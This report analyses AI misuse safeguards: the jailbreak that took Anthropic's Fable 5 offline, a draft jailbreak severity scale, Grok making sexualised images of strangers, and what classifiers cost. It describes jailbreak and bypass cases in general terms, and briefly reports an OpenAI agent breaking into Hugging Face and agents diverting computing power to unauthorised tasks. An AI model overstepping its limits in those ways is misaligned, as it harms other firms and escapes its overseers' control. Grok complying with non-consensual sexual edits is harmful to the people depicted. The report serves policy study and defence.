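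The bypass may not have been the government's only reason for the order. Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The company was also suing the Pentagon over the use of its models in autonomous weapons, but Sacks denied any connection between the order and earlier disputes. If the suspicion about China did contribute to the order, a better classifier on Fable 5 would have done little to address it.

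### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main technical argument was that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It later confirmed in tests that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders normally ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report.

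The security expert Schneier (2026) was harsher in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, writing that Anthropic had added guardrails to stop anyone from using the model for cyberattacks and that people had got past them within days.

Anthropic's own categories give Schneier some support. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block, and the Amazon researchers got at least one exploit demonstration from the model. Anthropic called the behaviour "a borderline case" involving only routine defensive work. The harm was probably negligible if Haiku 4.5 could produce the same code, but a safeguard still failed to stop something close to its intended target.

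The comparison with weaker models is also incomplete, because it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were minor and already known. It does not show what the same technique would have produced on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 could find. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, the danger was the ability that the safeguards restricted, and a small bypass mattered because it might lead to a larger one. Anthropic reported that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and nothing in the public accounts contradicts this, but officials who had learned of the bypass the night before could not have been sure of it.

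### The patch

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and by 30 June it was doing so in over 99% of cases. The company expected the few answers that still got through to lack the detail an attacker would need. The US government's testers at CAISI tried the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June.

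This outcome supports one of Sacks's points, that the flaw was fixable. Once the company had the details, it needed less than three weeks to fix it, including the negotiations. But the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which many customers use the model for all day. A developer can always patch a flaw by widening what the classifier flags to include more harmless requests, but this burdens people who had nothing to do with the attack.

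The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence about others, such as the 11 jailbreaks that 0DIN had found to work before the shutdown. But Fable 5 resisted the known techniques in FAR.AI's July tests, so its remaining weaknesses are not easy to find with a low-effort search.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that analysed the dispute while the model was still offline, similarly argued that a classifier only approximates the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, so attackers can always exploit some part of it. But CNAS also cited Anthropic's January 2026 results as evidence that developers can harden their defences enough to minimise attacks.

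### Would the standard halt all releases?

Anthropic warned on 12 June that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Taken literally, this is hard to dispute, since UK AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. It is less clear what officials required. Sacks spoke of patching one jailbreak, but Lowell reported in *Trump administration demands Anthropic fix jailbreak vulnerabilities in Claude Fable 5* that officials wanted the company to fix its jailbreak problem before any re-release. Lowell also reported that security experts considered complete prevention impossible.

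The government eventually accepted a fix for one technique, although the company still wrote, on the day the controls ended, that full robustness was probably impossible. The government had either never required full robustness or had dropped that requirement.

Releases continued, but they became slower and more dependent on officials. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said that such a process should not become the default. It released the model more widely that summer, although UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, a more serious kind of weakness than the one that took Fable 5 offline. The two cases are hard to explain with any consistent rule about jailbreaks, though the models also had different abilities.

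Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. In its statement of 12 June, it had accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. After the model's return, Anthropic published a draft scale, on which it had been working with industry partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on the sum of its scores on four criteria:

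- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Suppose a researcher finds a wording that gets a model to locate one type of memory error in internet router software, including errors that no other public model can find. The technique works on many brands of router but doesn't find other types of flaw. It takes dozens of attempts and careful rewording, and the model still refuses to write an exploit. The researcher spent months finding it and reports it privately.

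Capability gain would be high, perhaps 3 out of 4, because even an expert would learn something new. Breadth would be low but above zero, because zero is for a technique that works on only a single flaw. Ease of weaponisation would also be low, since the attacker has to coax the model and then write the exploit without its help. Discoverability would be zero, because the technique took months of specialist work and a trusted person is keeping it secret. With one high score and three low ones, this jailbreak would probably be rated low or medium overall.

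If someone then posts the wording online, discoverability rises to its maximum and the level may rise too, although the model behaves as before. Assessors can also use their judgement to raise the level, but not to lower it below the calculated score. They might raise it if one of the errors turns out to be a critical flaw in widely used equipment, or if the developer has no quick way to block the technique.

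A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0, or informational, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon technique would get that rating, so the scale builds in the company's side of the June argument. The rule is sensible for deciding which reports to handle first, but an official worried about what a small bypass might lead to would want to know how close it came to the dangerous abilities, which a score of zero doesn't show.

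Scoring also depends on facts that take a lot of work to establish. To rate capability gain, someone has to run the same task on a range of other models and tools, as Anthropic did over two weeks in June. In an emergency, officials may have to decide before anyone has run these tests.

The scale had not become an agreed standard by November, when the Frontier Model Forum put forward its own system for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira describes the Forum's system as a proposal and compares it to CVSS, which security teams use to score ordinary software flaws. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House announced a framework in August for evaluating the abilities of leading models but chose not to release it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it grades jailbreaks. CNAS had recommended that the government collect reports of new jailbreaks in one place, assess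 their severity and match its response to the result.

### Later changes to the safeguards

Anthropic has since relaxed some of the restrictions. In August it narrowed the safety margin for biology so that the classifier would block many fewer harmless questions. According to its system card, Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, blocks the same risky dual-use exchanges in cybersecurity but is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. This appears to cover much of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. If so, Anthropic now permits as ordinary defensive work a behaviour that led to the withdrawal of its best public model a few months earlier.

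The change came with a stronger underlying model, since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 match or exceed Mythos 5 in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. There is little outside evidence on the new version's safeguards. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence added Fable 5.1 to its automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the new version also resisted most attempts. The institute counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The attacks covered ten categories of harm, so they do not closely test the cybersecurity classifiers.

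Anthropic also looked for an alternative to the 30-day data retention that had damaged its goodwill with customers. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September the company introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which monitors automatically for misuse without retaining customers' data. A company with confidential code may accept this more readily. But if the monitors miss an attack, investigators who learn of it later will probably have no stored conversations to search.

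## Grok's sexualised images of real people, 2025–2026

Fable 5 went offline because of a narrow way around safeguards that its developer had worked hard on. Five months earlier, people had used Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to sexualise photographs of strangers, often just by asking. Grok's developer was then called xAI, later became SpaceXAI, and is now SpaceX Super Intelligence, a subsidiary of SpaceX. Reporters tried the same requests on rival products, which makes the case a good test of FAR.AI's claim that weak security is a choice.

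### Nine days of image requests

xAI launched an image generator, Grok Imagine, in 2025 with a "spicy mode" for adult content, as Fortune (2026) describes. In December, Grok's image editing became available to all users. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photo, tag Grok's account and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture in public. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before that post, and more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January.

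Three groups examined what the images showed. Conger and colleagues at the New York Times ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023, examined a random sample of 20,000. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) analysed another 20,000 for the research group AI Forensics.

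| Group | Dates of the images | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1–7 January | sexualised images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | people in underwear, bikinis or similar | 53% | none given |

The shares differ partly because the groups used different definitions. CCDH counted anyone in swimwear, so its total includes pictures like Musk's. None of the three groups could tell who had agreed to be shown this way, but Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies tagging Grok, whatever they asked for, were to somebody else's post.

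The number of images of children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Bouchaud manually checked the images that an AI model had flagged as showing people aged 18 or younger, and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing. At that lower rate, Grok would still have made about 7,000. CCDH's definition was broader than legal definitions of child sexual abuse material, so its estimate does not show how many images were illegal, although some commentators describe all 23,000 as such material.

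### No jailbreak needed

Fortune reported that on 6 January, after days of public outrage, Grok still complied with a plain request to put a woman in a transparent bikini. Ordinary words such as "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini" stood out in the image requests Bouchaud collected. Grok also complied when users asked in plain language for a terrorist group's flag, and Bouchaud concluded from this that xAI was not filtering requests adequately.

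The company, however, blamed people "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" in a November 2026 statement quoted in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). Some people certainly did this. Indicator described Telegram users swapping tips in January, and nobody has measured what share of the images took such effort. But users didn't need to get around the safeguards to make a picture of a stranger in a bikini.

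The same statement describes classifiers that screen every request and check every image. xAI did not say whether they were running at the turn of the year. If they were, the company had set them to allow these images.

xAI's written instructions to the model were permissive too. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports Virginia's allegation that they told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Adults do use "girl" for grown women, so a developer might write this to avoid false positives. It is a poor default for a tool that undresses people in photographs, where a wrong guess can produce a sexual image of a child.

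### The same requests to rival products

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok in two rounds, on 14–16 January and 27–28 January, after X had announced restrictions. They submitted fully clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, telling Grok in invented scenarios that the people pictured had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person.

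The reporters sent identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused all of them. This is the strongest evidence in the case that xAI's failure was not due to a limit of the technology, since three competitors already had safeguards that stopped these requests.

It also answers part of the argument about context. A photograph does not show whether the person in it has agreed to an edit, but the reporters had told Grok this in their requests, and Grok only had to act on it. xAI's text models could act on what a request said in other fields. In FAR.AI's tests that July, Grok 4.5 refused openly harmful requests about weapons unless the testers added a jailbreak.

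The Reuters reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex, so their test does not show how Grok handled the worst requests. They also did not report trying harmless edits, such as putting oneself in a swimsuit for a holiday picture, so Grok's rivals may have refused some of those too.

Rivals' safeguards could also be broken. In July, researchers at the security company Mindgard found that a simple jailbreak for ChatGPT also got sexual and violent images from Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). An attacker could therefore get past both companies' filters, but in January a casual user needed a trick only for ChatGPT.

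### How fast the restrictions came and how well they held

X's early response was to warn users. According to TechSpot, a spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a paywall changes who can request an edit but not which edits the tool allows. The paywall has some value as a safeguard because payment helps to identify the user.

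On 14 January, two weeks after the surge began, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This restriction required no new research, and X could have applied it before launch.

The rule worked fairly well on the public account. When Conger and colleagues checked about a week later, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though it still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. But X had not extended the rule to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, had already reported that people used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

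In Reuters' second round, at the end of January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%, compared with 82% in the first. Reuters could not tell whether the company had changed anything. With so few requests, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

Later evidence is thinner. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found such images still on Grok's platform, but old images can stay online after a tool stops making new ones. Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results when they tested Grok shortly before the state sued in November.

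### Permissiveness as a selling point

xAI advertised from the start that Grok would take "spicy questions" that most rival systems refuse, according to Rankin's description of Virginia's complaint. On 6 January, while regulators were demanding explanations, X's head of product announced record engagement without mentioning the images. Virginia's attorney general argues that for these companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature".

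That is a plaintiff's argument, and xAI's interest in adult content does not prove that it wanted people to digitally undress strangers. A company can allow nude images of imaginary adults while blocking those of real people. Musk made this distinction on 14 January, when he wrote that Grok's adult setting should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones.

Grok's weak safeguards may be due to neglect as much as strategy. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. More investment would have helped whether xAI left the safeguards out on purpose or never assigned anyone to build them.

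### What would have stayed difficult

Even a careful developer would struggle to judge age. Bouchaud found that the women in Grok's images had a median apparent age of 22.5, so a classifier that is often wrong by a few years would either let through many images of teenagers or block many of adults. A rule against all revealing edits of real people avoids the problem, because the developer doesn't have to determine anyone's age or whether they consented. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about nude images in general. Such a rule blocks some legitimate work, such as a shop showing its swimwear on a model it has hired. The developer also has to decide what counts as revealing, as the leotards showed.

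People whom Grok refuses can use another app, or download an image model and alter it themselves. Silverman interviewed a mother in Pennsylvania whose teenage daughter was one of five girls in sexualised videos that a classmate had allegedly made with an app other than Grok.

Yet these alternatives had not publicly produced anything on Grok's scale. Conger and colleagues compared Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Even by the lower estimate, Grok posted that many sexualised images of women about every five hours. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work than a picture, but it suggests that a safeguard on one popular product can prevent much harm even when other tools exist.

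A developer can also try to keep abuse images out of a model's training data. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of online pictures, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used the collection to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION, the nonprofit that compiled it, took it offline and in August 2024 released a version without 2,236 links to suspected material. Models trained on clean data still need filters, because a model that has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography may be able to combine them. A proposed class action from August 2026 alleges that xAI trains Grok on abusive images Grok has produced, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. No court has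 ruled on that claim.

### What regulators and courts require

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A platform must take "proportionate measures" to keep users from encountering illegal content such as intimate image abuse, and must assess the risks beforehand, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). A platform can meet this duty even if some illegal images get through, so X cannot defend itself merely by showing that perfect prevention is impossible. Ofcom's codes of practice list adequately staffed moderation teams among the measures.

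The investigation has moved slowly, and by October Ofcom had made no finding against X. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction because the Act covers only some kinds of chatbot. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks, including in a report that the law may have required before launch. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The case was still pending on 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another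 law when it had not yet enforced the existing one.

Governments elsewhere acted faster. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January. In the United States, Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* reports that 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI that it must devote "sufficient attention and resources" to preventing such images. They also wanted X's users to be able to decide whether Grok may edit their pictures. Letting users decide in advance avoids guessing whether they consent.

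Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, arguing that the companies had misled consumers about their safeguards. According to Oregon, Grok lacked several protections that are standard in the industry, including adequate testing before release and filters on both requests and images. The state also cites a rise in reports of suspected child exploitation from xAI and X, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January. That rise is ambiguous, since better detection would also produce more reports. If the cases reach trial, the companies can contest whether competitors had these protections and how well they worked.

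Minnesota went further and made companies liable for enabling users to create nude images of real people, with fines of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts free speech. In September a federal judge called the constitutional questions complex but let the state enforce the law while the case continues (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota because it feared the fines. The company could therefore stop the abuse there by switching features off, but it apparently did not trust its filters to catch every forbidden image if the features stayed on.

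## What safeguards cost and what developers spend

Switching features off in Minnesota would have spared xAI the work of building a better filter, but xAI would also have lost the customers there who used those features legitimately. Safeguards that target misuse more precisely lose fewer customers but cost more to build and run. A developer that knows exactly how to stop an attack still has to decide how much the protection is worth.

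### What a known defence costs

The cost of the computing power that safeguards use is the easiest to measure, and it has fallen fast. In about a year, the extra computation required by Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to probably less than 1%. A developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models would have paid $237 million for the older design and would probably pay less than $10 million for the newer one.

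Salaries are also small next to the income of the largest developers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion. Two hundred specialists at $1 million a year each would cost about 0.3% of annual revenue at that pace. Specialists are harder to find than the money to pay them, which is why Anthropic took staff from other teams to double its safeguards group before launching Fable 5. A small developer needs many of the same specialists but has a fraction of the income.

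Delaying a release can cost more than either. Anthropic's revenue in that quarter averaged about $180 million a day. If a new model would raise this by 5%, delaying it four weeks for more testing would cost the company about $250 million in revenue, and a rival might also launch first.

The cost of losing customers is harder to estimate. Mowshowitz lists the data retention that came with Fable 5 among the reasons Anthropic's revenue grew by "only" 45% over the quarter. But he also mentions unpopular models, a strong competitor and possible seasonal effects, so how much of the slowdown data retention caused is unknown. False positives also drive customers away, and they vastly outnumber attacks when misuse is rare.

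### A million false alarms a day

Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day and one in a million is dangerous, which makes 1,000 dangerous requests. Its classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The company then has 990 real alarms and about a million false ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged request is dangerous is

p t / [ p t + (1 − p) f ]

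where p is the share of requests that are dangerous, t is the share of dangerous requests that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags. With these numbers the chance is about 0.1%, or one in 1,011.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the company does with a flag. If it only declines to answer, a customer who sends ten requests a day is wrongly refused about four times a year. If it bans every account it flags, it could lose a million honest customers in a day. If it has a person read each flagged conversation for five minutes, it needs more than 10,000 readers working eight-hour days.

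A more careful second check changes the picture. Suppose it also catches 99% of the dangerous requests it sees, but wrongly keeps only 1% of the harmless ones. Because it reads only a thousandth of the traffic, it can use 100 times as much computation per request as the first check and still add just a tenth to that check's cost. If a third check of the same quality follows, the numbers are:

| | Dangerous requests still flagged | Harmless requests still flagged | Share of flags that are real |
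|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| After two | 980 | 10,000 | 9% |
| After three | 970 | 100 | 91% |

After two checks, about 115 readers could do the work of 10,000. But each stage misses another ten or so dangerous requests, which no later check can catch.

The table's figures are too optimistic because they hold only if the checks make mistakes independently. Suppose 5,000 of the million false alarms come from people like the hospital's security consultant, whose requests read exactly like a criminal's. Any check of the text that flags the criminals' requests will flag the consultants' too. After three checks, about 5,000 false alarms remain instead of 100, and only one flag in six is real. A fourth check, or even a tenth, would barely change that ratio.

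The company then needs information that is not in the request. Suppose the 1,000 dangerous requests come from ten accounts that send 100 each. Each collects about 99 flags in a day, while an ordinary account that sends 100 requests has about a one in ten chance of collecting any. Fewer than one in ten million ordinary accounts would collect five if false alarms fell at random, but they are concentrated in some accounts, and a virologist might collect dozens in a normal working day. An attacker can also spread the requests over many accounts.

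All these figures also depend on one request in a million being dangerous. If the true share were one in ten thousand, the same classifier would still raise a million false alarms, but it would catch 99,000 dangerous requests, and one flag in 11 would be real after a single check. This is one reason to use strict classifiers on a service that mostly attracts biologists or hackers, and looser ones on a general chatbot.

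### OpenAI's 20%

Estimating what a safeguard should cost is much easier than finding out what a developer spends. In the best-known public commitment, made in July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes this as additional to the company's existing work on misuse and other risks, so even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, none of that computing power would have gone to misuse safeguards such as ransomware filters.

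In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team it had created for this work, which then had about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never came close to receiving the promised 20%, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly on resigning that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

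One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never defined how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the company's total with every new data centre.

Five US senators then asked OpenAI, in a letter that Senator Schatz's office published, whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise to allocate 20% to "safety-related research" over multiple years. That category is much broader than the one in the original announcement, and a company could fill it with work it would have done anyway.

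### What companies tell raters

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked developers how many full-time technical staff worked in their safety teams. In the published answers, only Z.ai gave a number, reporting more than ten people in a centre for immediate product safety, which includes jailbreak prevention and classifiers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their size.

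A single total for safety spending would have revealed little about spending on misuse prevention, because "safety" covers very different work. Most of the teams on OpenAI's list study the model's own behaviour, such as whether it schemes or whether its written reasoning is faithful. Some of that research may lead to better monitors, but its main purpose is not to stop criminals. OpenAI also told the institute that its nonprofit foundation would invest at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026, with "AI resilience" as a core area. That area includes outside testing, industry standards and basic safety research, but OpenAI did not say how much each would receive.

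Outsiders can compare developers' safety ratings in place of their budgets. For the *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from the same nine companies. They took 1,188 items from public safety tests, reworded them in ways meant to preserve the harm, and also placed them in simulated workplaces.

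| Company | Safety practice, from 0 to 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, out of 100 (Emmerson and colleagues) | Cyberattacks, out of 100 (Emmerson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 85.7 | 73.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 82.4 | 67.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 60.9 | 52.3 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 37.5 | 34.3 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 62.8 | 61.1 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
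| xAI | 0.65 | 65.4 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 29.2 | 23.5 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

Both ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and DeepSeek and Mistral at the bottom, but they differ sharply on xAI. The institute's experts gave it an F and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, while Emmerson and colleagues ranked its models above OpenAI's for cyberattacks. But their rewordings are mild compared with the combined jailbreaks that FAR.AI used on Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 per successful jailbreak. A model with weak safeguards can score well if it is tested only with mild attacks. When Emmerson and colleagues counted only the worst response to each item, scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

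The institute's grades reflect much besides misuse, including whistleblower policies and military contracts. Its most widely reported finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety measures were eroding before governments had a durable replacement. That seems right for pause promises, but safeguards against misuse became stronger at Anthropic and OpenAI over the same period.

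### When others bear the harm

Economists have a standard reason to expect developers to spend too little on safeguards. A developer pays for the whole safeguard but would suffer only part of the harm it prevents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, a hospital hit by ransomware may never learn which model helped to write it.

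Suppose a safeguard costs C and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by d, and the disaster would do damage H. Society gains from the safeguard if

C < d × H

but a developer that bears only a share s of the damage gains only if

C < s × d × H

If a disaster would cost $2 billion and a safeguard lowers its chance from 2% to 1%, society should be willing to pay up to $20 million for the safeguard. A developer that expects to bear a tenth of the damage would pay at most $2 million, so it would turn down the safeguard if it cost $10 million.

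Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds another reason for underinvestment that does not depend on harm to strangers. In his mathematical model, one developer supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot to serve customers. The agencies suffer when the chatbot misbehaves, so they value a safer one. But the developer decides how much safety work to do before it negotiates fees, and the agencies keep part of the benefit in the bargaining, so the developer may invest too little.

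Agencies tend to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so part of its added profit comes from them. Competition can therefore raise spending on safety as well as lower it.

But this works best for accidents. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that does not give its customers bad legal advice, but it has little reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same model to plan a cyberattack. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that safety work never makes the model less useful, although stricter filters against misuse often do.

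*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents that divert a firm's computing power to unauthorised tasks. Investors lose money when an agent stops doing useful work, so they have a reason to prevent this, but they may not bear the full cost if the agent also damages other firms. Developers have even less incentive to prevent misuse, because a criminal customer usually pays the same fees as an honest one.

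### Does anything push the other way?

Concern for their reputation gives developers some incentive to invest in safeguards. In August 2026 Fortune described the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agent as a publicity crisis that was costing the company millions. That case involved the model's own behaviour rather than misuse, though, and nobody had to investigate which developer was responsible. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says in a summary of its index that it publishes its grades to create the same kind of pressure before something goes wrong. Public anger had less effect on X, which announced record engagement while Grok was undressing strangers in images.

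Liability may influence developers more than criticism does. Minnesota's fines led xAI to plan a shutdown there after months of criticism had not produced a reliable fix, though a shutdown would also stop harmless uses. Liability would be harder to establish for cyberattacks and weapons, because a victim would first have to prove that a particular model made a difference.

Governments can penalize a developer more heavily than any court can, as when Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 18 days. But no consistent rule about jailbreaks seems to explain why officials treated Fable 5 more harshly than GPT-5.6. If a penalty depends so little on the quality of a company's safeguards, it gives developers a stronger reason to build relationships with officials than to improve the safeguards.

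Company structure could help too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. This lets directors defend a safeguard that does not pay for itself, but it does not require them to fund any particular one. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

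Competition remains the main pressure against spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster ones, and some of the weakened pause promises now depend on what competitors do. But the two developers whose models best resisted FAR.AI's tests are also among the most successful, so good safeguards evidently haven't ruined their business, though perhaps only rich companies can afford to lose the customers whom strict filters annoy.

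### How much protection more money buys

Tsoy assumes that spending on safety has diminishing returns. The cost of using a model, including the cost of accidents, is

a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b sets how much imperfect training adds, and β sets how fast more data helps. If β is 0.5, a developer must quadruple its data to halve the avoidable part of the cost. Going from 10,000 examples to 40,000 halves it, and halving it again takes 160,000. Tsoy bases this shape on the measured learning curves of AI models.

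Accidents happen more or less at random, whereas an attacker looks for weaknesses that the training missed. A developer that halves the number of weaknesses may therefore cut successful attacks by less than half, or not at all if the attacker already knows one that remains. It may also cut them by much more than half if it fixes the only weakness that is easy to exploit.

The returns on safeguard spending so far seem to have depended on how good a developer's safeguards already were. DeepSeek could have blocked a jailbreak that had been public for months, and xAI could have copied restrictions on image editing that three competitors already had. A modest sum buys such companies a lot of protection. Anthropic also found designs that protected better and used far less computation, so its returns on research were not simply diminishing. The benefit of spending another $100 million on the best-defended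 models is much less certain, since years of research and ever larger networks have still not produced a robust image classifier.

Cheap AI labour makes it harder to stay ahead. If attempts succeed independently, the expected cost of finding a jailbreak is

cost per attempt / success rate

At 5 cents per attempt and one success in 10,000, an attacker would pay $500 on average for each success. If attempts become ten times cheaper, that falls to $50, and the developer must cut the success rate to one in 100,000 to bring it back to $500. Automated attack programs can also raise the success rate by using each failure to adjust later attempts.

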